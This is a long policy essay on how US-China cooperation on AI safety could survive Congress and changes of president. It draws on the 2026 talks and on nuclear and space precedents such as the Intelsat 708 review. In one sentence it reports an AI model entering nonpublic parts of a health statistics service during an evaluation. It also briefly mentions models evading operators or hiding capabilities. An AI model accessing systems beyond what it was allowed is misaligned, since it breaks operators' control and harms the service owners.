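# How AI cooperation with a rival state could survive domestic opposition

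## What cooperation is proposed and how opponents can stop it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Firms in the United States and China do most of that work, and the two governments regard each other as rivals in it. Since May 2026 the governments have also been discussing shared dangers: a model helping someone make a new pathogen, a model evading its operators, and one government mistaking a malfunction for an attack by the other.

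Any agreement from such talks has to survive American politics as well as the negotiations. Xi Jinping, China's president, faces no competitive election, and his legislature is unlikely to refuse him money. A US president has to contend with elections and a Congress that may refuse funding, and leaves office on a date known in advance. So whether or not one thinks cooperation is wise, it is worth asking what would keep an agreement with a rival in force in Washington long enough to matter.

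### The range of proposals

Proposals for AI cooperation range from a telephone line to a shared laboratory. For a domestic critic, they differ mainly in how much each country would have to show the other.

An incident channel exposes the least. It is a direct line over which two governments warn each other of serious AI incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model acting outside its operators' control. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel between only two countries, limited to technical information and used routinely between emergencies so that it works during one. Attacks that a government has plainly ordered would go through other channels. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue for much the same purpose, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under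 which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss encounters at sea. They conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some use in attending. However, Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024.

Exchanging testing methods would reveal more to a rival. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as find new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, ranks sharing these tests among the most valuable things the two countries could do, but concedes that knowing how to test for a capability can come close to knowing how to build it. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model 25 percent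 safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Where the details are too sensitive, officials could discuss only their broad approach to testing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a similar arrangement, in which technical specialists from government agencies would meet regularly without trading concessions. The two sides would discuss limits on what firms may release only later, if at all, after building some trust. Export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, would stay in a separate negotiation. Sheehan is firmer on that point and would have American officials walk away if their counterparts offered safety measures only in exchange for chips.

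In joint safety research, American and Chinese scientists would work together on problems such as how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. They would have to share unpublished methods and perhaps access to models. Critics worry about capability spillover, in which work meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable.

Mutual inspection of data centres would let foreign inspectors or instruments into the buildings where firms train their models. Each government could then check how many chips the other runs and roughly what they are used for. Inspection is a form of verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement without having to trust it. A binding limit on AI development would probably need inspection, because an outsider has trouble telling a forbidden training run from ordinary computing. However, each country would have to let foreigners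 see inside some of its most valuable industrial sites.

Pooled development exposes the most, because the two countries would build frontier models together and share chips, staff and results. It is outright capability sharing, which means giving a rival knowledge, hardware or access that helps it build more powerful AI.

Official talks have reached only the more cautious of these proposals. The governments have agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), they plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models. Sheehan thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, which would rule out mutual inspection and anything more ambitious.

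### The case against cooperating

The most influential argument against cooperation in Washington is that it would make the rival more capable. A Chinese laboratory that learns how American firms test for a dangerous skill also learns that the skill is achievable, and may learn which methods bring it out. It could benefit without misusing anything, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more effective as a product or a weapon. Nobody can take the knowledge back if relations worsen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks on the American side, holds a version of this view. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says he called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being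 used for cyberattacks.

Opponents also say that talks stall American action. An administration that wants a warm summit has a reason to postpone new export controls or sanctions, and the rival can prolong the talks to encourage that delay. Another fear is that the talks will lead to rules that bind American firms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Events in November weaken the stalling argument somewhat. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on a Monday, three days before the two presidents met. The new limits extended to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. This is only one case,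 and opponents can fairly reply that the public never sees the measures an administration quietly drops.

Opponents also argue that China breaks its promises. In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. By late 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of violating that pledge. Cheating is harder to detect in AI than in most technologies, because a secret training run involves no visible explosion or missile silo. Even honest parties may disagree about what they promised. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of their May summit and finds that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026)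 treats the rivalry as unchanged after that summit and the commitments as still untested.

The remaining objection is that an agreement on AI safety lends the Chinese government legitimacy by presenting it as a responsible custodian of the technology. Sheehan, who favours engagement, acknowledges that China's early AI rules were meant to control what AI produced and spread online, so that it would not weaken the state's hold on information. To someone who sees the use of AI to maintain that hold as one of the main dangers, a joint safety programme with the Chinese government is a contradiction, and a photograph of the two presidents shaking hands on it would help China's president politically.

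Defenders of cooperation most often answer that Washington signed arms agreements with Moscow throughout the Cold War without approving of the Soviet system. The objections do not all apply to the same proposals, which matters when designing an agreement. The fear of losing capability applies much more to joint research than to a telephone line. The fear of broken promises matters most where one side has given something up in return. The objection that cooperation lends the rival legitimacy applies equally to every proposal, including the telephone line, so careful technical design will not answer it.

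### Four ways an agreement fails at home

Opponents can block an agreement before it starts. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 of its 100 members can stop one. Presidents often avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate as a treaty. Congress can still forbid the cooperation by law, and officials inside the administration can delay it by refusing an export licence or a visa. Events abroad can also stop an agreement. In January 1980, after Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Senate never voted on it.

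Congress can also refuse to fund an agreement. This is easier for opponents because they can add a sentence to a large spending bill that the president is unwilling to veto, without needing a majority against the policy itself. Since 2011 such a sentence has kept NASA from spending on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises it or the agency certifies that the work carries no security risk. The restriction has stayed in force under several presidents of both parties.

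An investigation can discredit existing cooperation by finding, or alleging, that something valuable leaked. In 1998 and 1999, a House committee led by Christopher Cox investigated the help that American satellite makers had given Chinese engineers after failed rocket launches. During the investigation, Congress moved the licensing of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department. The findings need not be conclusive to have an effect, because scientists and firms drop out on their own once taking part could hurt a career or a company's reputation.

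If a president made an agreement without Congress, a successor can also leave it without Congress, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A dialogue is even easier to abandon, because a government only has to stop scheduling meetings. American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but the talks lapsed before he left office. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) pointed out in September 2026 that the May 2024 dialogue was still the last one. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks as one way to support the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the White House and the State Department ran them as a specialised exchange on security and risk.

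An agreement is *politically survivable* if the government approves, funds and implements it, and if it outlasts a change of president or of the majority in Congress. Calling an agreement survivable does not mean it is good, and a good agreement can fail within a year.

### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese talks of 2026 have not produced a treaty. The public record consists of separate written statements from each government and officials' comments to reporters. A committee or a later president can hold an administration to a published statement far more easily than to a spoken remark.

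Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from Xinhua, reports that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Its source is Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who was answering a question at a daily briefing on 19 May. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that this confirmed earlier remarks by Bessent, so on the American side the dialogue began with an official's remarks.

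Little happened in public over the summer. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington for what would be the first AI dialogue under this administration. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the visit and focused on the incident channel. According to Stan, the Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

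At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Trump seemed less eager, judging by the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), which described him as resisting curbs. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House published a fact sheet with the terms.

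The September terms are the most definite ones in writing. In the American text, the two countries establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agree on a communication channel for incidents. The White House added that both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's text, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), also includes the dialogue, the November round and the channel, but calls the forum a "China-U.S. AI dialogue". The difference in name is minor, but it shows that one government's summary may not record exactly what both accepted.

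Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing public on who would staff the line or what should follow an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack, which is the error the channel is meant to prevent. By then, Bessent had described a fuller American agenda in a November speech, including checks on advanced systems before release, but China's published summary included none of it.

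The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to remain always under human control, and Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". These are statements of what the two leaders would like, reported by one of the two governments. A day later, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither side had explained how it would work, according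 to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

| 2026 | In a government's written text | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| May | Nothing on AI in the US fact sheet | An AI dialogue (Bessent, then Guo at a press briefing) |
| September | A dialogue, a round in November, an incident channel (both governments) | Alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (US proposal) |
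| November | Xi's call for human control of AI, Trump's for cooperation (China's account) | Checks before release; humans in military decisions (Bessent) |

The September arrangement is hard to block or defund because it needs no vote and hardly any money, but a future president could end it simply by not scheduling the next meeting. An investigation would have little to examine so far, because neither government has announced that it has handed anything over.

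### Five questions for every precedent

Governments have helped or worked with rivals before, on nuclear weapons, space and science, and advocates of AI cooperation tend to cite the cases that went well. A precedent is useful only if the conditions that made it work also hold for AI. Five questions help identify those conditions.

1. *Could the safety part be separated from the rest?* If a government could hand over the means of preventing an accident without the means of building the weapon, it had an answer ready for the charge that it was arming a rival.
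2. *Could the step be undone?* A government can cancel a visit or stop a shipment. It cannot make a rival forget a method. Sceptics in Congress find it easier to tolerate an experiment that they can end.
3. *Could compliance be checked without exposing secrets?* A president who can show that the other side is keeping its word has something to offer an investigating committee, but not if the checking itself gave secrets away.
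4. *Did the state or private firms own the technology?* The owner decides what there is to share, and a private owner has competitors, shareholders and lobbyists.
5. *Did the lead last longer than the politics took?* An offer to share or withhold something loses its value if the rival has it anyway by the time the Senate has voted.

The answers on separation, reversal and checking depend on the technical details of each proposal, but those on ownership and the lead can be given now.

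Private firms own frontier AI, which complicates even the incident channel. An American president who promises prompt warnings is partly promising the conduct of companies the government does not own. The strongest American models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the nearest Chinese models also come from companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. EconoTimes mentions an episode in June 2026 in which, by OpenAI's account, one of its models entered nonpublic parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI was in a position to know what its model had been doing, but a government could pass on a warning about such an event only after the company had told it. Beijing may be better placed here, since Sheehan describes a Chinese system of mandatory model registration and testing,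 the most extensive and detailed AI regulation in the world.

The size of the American lead depends on what is measured, and for the models themselves it is short. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months in October. Both figures compare released models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap may be larger.

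The lead looks much longer in computing power. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The estimate compares two data centers, not two countries, but Epoch's explanation applies more broadly: Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American designer Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Bessent guessed in the CNBC interview that China is "probably many years behind" in chips.

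AI models advance faster than governments reach agreements. The governments agreed to talk in May and six months later had not published a definition of an incident. A Chinese laboratory three months behind in May would have matched the American models of that month by August. Treaties take longer, and the Senate needed more than seven months in 2010 to approve New START, an arms treaty with Russia that had a good deal of support. On these figures, a lead in models would end before even a quick agreement was reached, but a lead in chips might last through a slow negotiation. An opponent can argue that if the country is only three months ahead, it should not give up even a week of that lead. Supporters can respond that a secret that will last only three months is worth very little, and that Washington should get something for it while it can.

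## Safety help to rivals before AI

A government that works with a rival on a dangerous technology often describes the work as safety only, meaning that it reduces dangers both countries face and transfers no capability. American officials and companies gave safety help to Moscow and Beijing several times before AI became an issue, and some of these arrangements fared much better at home than others.

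In *Keep your enemies safer* (European Journal of International Relations, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four US decisions about whether to help another nuclear power guard its weapons against accident, theft or misuse. The best-known device for this is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

| Recipient | Period | Help in question | American decision |
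|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The basic idea of the PAL | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex safety and security methods | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex safety and security methods | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Shared |

### Four decisions about nuclear safety

Washington locked its own weapons first. In December 1960, members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Some commanders disliked the locks because a late code could leave them unable to fire.

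The same reasoning applied to Soviet weapons, because a missile launched by a rogue officer would do as much damage as one launched on orders. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, hoping that Moscow would adopt the idea. He explained what the locks were for but gave no circuit diagrams. The speech needed no export licence, appropriation or vote, so opponents had few ways to stop it.

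Harold Agnew, a physicist who had been on the 1960 tour and later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and brought back a Chinese request for PAL technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The officials' reading of the treaty also looks doubtful. The treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in 1964.

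The question came up again in the 1990s, the period Ding studies. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, concluded with colleagues in 1994 that Chinese warheads depended on careful handling and apparently lacked one-point safety, which means that a warhead will not produce a significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off by accident at a single point. Chinese weapons scientists said they wanted to work on such problems, but the State Department confined the exchanges to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. By Hecker's account, most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

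Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might seize one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the Bush administration had debated offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, and decided that the law did not permit it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle here because it does not recognize Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. The United States instead sent helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment, and trained Pakistani guards.

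Russia received much more help. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, and in December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Some of the engineers already knew one another from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured the other's nuclear tests. Critics in Congress complained that American spending on guarding Russian weapons let Russia spend its own money on building new ones. Congress attached conditions to the funds but kept providing them.

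### Feasibility and politics

Ding argues that feasibility explains this pattern better than political risk. The idea of a lock is easy to describe, and Soviet engineers could design their own from a description. By the 1990s, American locks sat deep inside the weapon, accepted several codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Engineers have to fit such a system to a particular warhead, and much of what they need is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. They have to discuss designs that both governments keep secret, and they will do that only with people they trust. By the mid-1990s, American engineers had that trust with Russians, but they had nothing like it with Pakistanis or, Ding argues, with the Chinese.

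Political risk is a poor predictor of which countries Washington helped. It told the Soviet Union about the locks on its nuclear weapons during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. It refused similar help to Pakistan while Pakistan was an American partner against al-Qaeda, and to China when relations with Beijing were far better than relations with Moscow had been in 1962.

The Chinese case fits Ding's theory less well than the other three. Los Alamos had been receiving Chinese scientists since 1978, and China had let American weapons experts into its test site in 1990. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which had built trust with the Russians, and move on to weapons safety later. Washington's controls prevented this, and the laboratory lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists. So the lack of trust that Ding finds was partly due to officials not letting trust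 grow. Russian weapons institutes began working with their Chinese counterparts in 1992, and Hecker's team thought that by 1994 China might already have had Russian help with PALs.

On this account, framing still matters, though less than its advocates may hope. Describing help as safety cannot make a complex device easier to transfer, but it may persuade a government to let engineers meet years before anyone knows what they could usefully share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the PAL case, that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

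But relying on tacit knowledge also makes the framing harder to defend. If a safety project works because engineers pick up one another's ways of thinking, no official can give a congressional committee a full list of what the rival learned. An American satellite company faced this problem in 1996.

### The crash of Intelsat 708

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over before clearing the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds after liftoff. It was on its first commercial flight, carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American firm Loral. The explosion destroyed a nearby village. China reported six deaths, and other accounts put the number at about 100. According to the declassified report of Christopher Cox's House committee, available from GovInfo, this was the third Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite to fail in 38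 months.

Insurers had paid almost $500 million in claims for earlier Chinese failures, and they refused to cover the next launch until China produced a final report on the cause and let independent experts examine it. China's state launch company asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead the independent review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral and its American competitor Hughes, along with several Europeans and retired experts. Loral's president, Robert Berry, later said that he agreed because of serious safety problems at the launch site. Loral also had a commercial reason, because it needed to know by 10 May whether another of its satellites would fly on a Chinese rocket.

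Loral knew from the start that it had no export licence for the review. Two licences it had received for other launches that winter expressly excluded any discussion of rocket failures. At a company security meeting on 11 April, Stephen Bryen, an outside member, advised sending any report to the State Department before the Chinese saw it. Those present agreed, but nobody took responsibility for telling Lim. The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing, with no American official present, and on 7 May Loral's secretary to the committee faxed a draft report to China. The final version ran to about 200 pages with its attachments. About a week later, Robert Kovac, a Pentagon export analyst, learned of the review from an article in the trade paper Space News.

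Chinese investigators had blamed the crash on a broken wire in the inner frame of the unit that measures the rocket's orientation. The reviewers replied that this did not fully explain the flight data, pointed to two other possible faults and recommended tests for all three. The Chinese ran the tests, dropped their original explanation and traced the crash to a power amplifier in the unit's follow-up frame. The Defense Department judged it very likely that the review had led them to that finding.

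However, according to *China* (Kan, 2003), a chronology for the research service of the US Congress, Loral said that the Chinese had found the fault alone, that the reviewers had merely agreed with them and that no significant technology had changed hands. The first two claims are hard to reconcile with the reviewers' report and with China's change of diagnosis. American agencies disagreed about the third. A Pentagon office reportedly concluded in 1997 that the two companies had harmed national security by improving the guidance of Chinese nuclear missiles, while CIA analysts at the time found no "proliferation concerns".

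In July 1998 an interagency team tried to reconcile these views. It thought the review might have helped China find the cause sooner and might make its rockets and missiles more reliable. But it considered this guidance system an unlikely choice for a future intercontinental missile. Its main concern was that Chinese engineers had watched Westerners diagnose a failure and could apply the method to any rocket or missile.

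This concern was reasonable, because China used closely related boosters for satellites and for long-range missiles. Advice that reduced the risk to satellites, their insurers and villagers near the launch site could also make a missile more likely to deliver its warhead. AI researchers now worry about capability spillover for much the same reason. China reported 27 consecutive successful launches between October 1996 and the end of 2002. Kan treats this record as raising the question of whether American help contributed, but the record doesn't establish that it did, since Chinese engineers had good reason to improve their rockets anyway.

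The case became a national scandal in April 1998, two years after the crash, when the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. The public soon learned that Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and that President Bill Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for launch in China in February 1998, during the investigation. The head of the Justice Department's campaign finance task force reportedly wrote that the allegation against Schwartz probably did not merit any investigation. By then Republicans could accuse Clinton of selling missile secrets for campaign money.

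Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites to the Commerce Department in 1996. Congress reversed this two years later in a defence bill that returned satellites to the munitions list, the register of military goods whose export the State Department controls, from 15 March 1999. It passed the bill before the Cox Committee's Republicans and Democrats unanimously approved their classified report on 30 December 1998. The committee published a declassified version the following May. China's commercial satellite launches stopped after 2000. When Congress relaxed the rule for most other countries in 2013, it kept the restrictions on China.

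The Justice Department dropped its investigation, and no criminal case followed. Loral settled with the State Department in January 2002 "without admitting or denying the government's charges". The $20 million settlement consisted of a $14 million fine and $6 million for better export controls. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in early 2003 to a $32 million penalty over a longer list of charges. It was well documented that the review had no licence, but nobody proved in public that China had built a better missile because of it.

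A licence might not have protected Loral. After an earlier crash, in January 1995, Hughes had obtained the Commerce Department's permission to release its own analysis. A single licensing officer made that decision without consulting the Pentagon or the State Department. In December 1998 the Pentagon concluded that Hughes had taught Chinese engineers to correct serious flaws in the way they calculated the forces on a rocket in flight. In its official rebuttal of the Cox report, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999), China maintained that the disputed methods were used worldwide and that American and Soviet engineers had published them openly. Even if this was correct, it would not fully answer the Pentagon, since published methods could still have been new to the Chinese engineers.

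### How the laboratory exchanges ended

In October 1998 the Cox Committee extended its inquiry to the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The laboratories had been developing exchanges with Chinese institutes since 1994, with the State Department's approval. Workshops began in 1996, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised the work, and Hecker complained at the time that so much caution was stifling it.

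An accusation of espionage brought it down. In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The Cox Committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. In March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the Times admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

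A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence in April 1999. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme, though China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to make copies. The panel also advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts for safety and nonproliferation before giving them up. Scholars at Stanford called some of the Cox Committee's conclusions unwarranted. Brandt and Hecker (2023) write in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that the committee had accused China of using the exchanges themselves to gather intelligence, and that independent experts disputed this.

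China formally suspended the exchanges. The accusations had embarrassed its weapons scientists at home, where even friends and relatives seemed to believe the scientists had stolen their achievements. When American officials tried to restart the work in the mid-2000s, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter confirming that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because they still believed the Cox report. Barack Obama endorsed the exchanges in 2008, but his administration did not confirm the two points in writing either.

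Hecker helped create the programme and regrets its loss, so this account is partisan, though some of it supports the critics. Hecker now believes that Chinese scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research, and that China's weapons academy later rebuilt itself on broadly American lines. An opponent could fairly say that this knowledge was the most valuable thing the laboratories had, and that visitors could gain it without seeing classified documents. But Chinese weapons scientists also learned from many other sources, including Western universities and Russian weapons institutes, and when the programme ended, the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons programme.

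The less sensitive work survived. American laboratories continued to help China's civilian nuclear institutes, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. From 2014 to 2020, a Stanford group met Chinese nuclear experts, including some from the weapons programme. Brandt and Hecker explain that the group largely avoided the technology-transfer problem by discussing threats and what a security system would need to do, leaving each country to build its own. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, but experts from both countries met unofficially near Beijing again in July 2026.

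### Rules of conduct at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a shared danger without either country giving the other technical help. American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s shadowing and harassing each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Naval officers from the two countries would meet every year to review complaints.

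President Richard Nixon's administration made the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with the Soviet Union as an executive agreement. Its annual meetings continued after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, which stopped SALT II. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters and thought that its low profile and management by professional officers had helped. Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988, but the agreement survived.

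An investigating committee would have found little to object to in the naval agreement, because both navies accepted the same restrictions and neither learned how to build a better ship. RAND suggests a similar approach to AI. It warns that helping China with technical safety risks advancing China's capabilities, and that discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting may be safer. Limiting cooperation in this way protects an agreement mainly from critics at home. Beijing cancelled maritime talks between American and Chinese officers in 2022 over Taiwan, although those talks also concern conduct rather than technology.

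### Why some arrangements held

In the Intelsat case, the safety help itself added to China's capability. Finding out why a rocket crashed makes the next one more reliable, whatever it carries, whereas a coded lock does not make a bomb more powerful and a promise not to aim a gun does not improve the gun. Even if Loral had waited for a licence, critics could truthfully have said that it had helped China build better rockets.

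The laboratory exchanges are harder to explain, because their official content was almost purely about safety. The programme with Russia involved more sensitive subjects and lasted much longer. One difference was that American and Russian weapons scientists met as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out about 45, and Hecker accepts that the Chinese had more to learn. People more readily suspect a partner of stealing when that partner is behind. Congress also had a reason to fund the Russian work, because the Soviet collapse had left thousands of warheads with a state that could barely pay its guards. Few in Washington were as alarmed about China's arsenal.

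The arrangements also differed in how long they needed political protection and how easily an official could account for them. McNaughton gave his speech in one evening, and no later Congress could undo it. The naval agreement needed protection for decades, but anyone could read its terms in a few pages. The laboratory exchanges needed new money and permissions every year, which left them vulnerable to a spying scandal that had begun elsewhere. Loral's reviewers had interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians with no American official present, so the company had no independent witness when Congress asked what the reviewers had told the Chinese.

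## Separating AI safety work from capability sharing

Few AI safety measures are as separate from capability as a coded lock on a bomb, which does not make the bomb more powerful. Many methods that make a model less likely to do harm also make it better at its job, so an opponent of cooperation has good reason to ask which methods an official means by "safety only."

### How safety research makes models more capable

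In its 2025 commentary, RAND gave examples of capability spillover from several kinds of safety work. The most direct is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that would rate highly. They use the method to stop a model from, say, explaining how to make a nerve agent. But raters also reward correct and useful answers, so the model gets better at following instructions in general. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. The method works whatever values the raters hold, so, as RAND points out, a developer can use it to make a model respect freedom and equality or adhere to Communist Party ideology.

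Tests for cyberattack ability are also useful to a rival as training material. Such a test typically gives a model a computer system to break into and checks automatically whether it got in. A safety team uses the score to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release, but a developer who wants a model that is better at hacking can have it attempt the same tasks thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked.

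Interpretability researchers study what the parts inside a model do, largely so that developers can show that a system is safe enough for its intended use. RAND notes that in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. H3, which academic researchers published in 2022, is probably one such design. Anthropic's interpretability team had found small circuits that let a model copy a pattern from earlier in a text, and the H3 researchers used similar copying tasks to find out what designs that needed less computing power were missing. Greater efficiency does not make a model safer, but it helps developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese developers are because of American export controls.

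An agreement can exclude human feedback by name because the gain from it is predictable. Interpretability research is harder to handle this way because nobody can say in advance which result will lead to a cheaper model.

However, spillover matters only if the rival doesn't already have the method. Chinese laboratories have used human feedback for years, so an American explaining the basic technique to them now would reveal nothing new. The sensitive details are the unpublished ones, such as how laboratories collect the ratings and which tricks make the training work at scale.

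### Four risks and four kinds of joint work

American and Chinese academics already write AI safety papers together. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main aim was to sort safety projects by what a government would risk by working on them with a rival.

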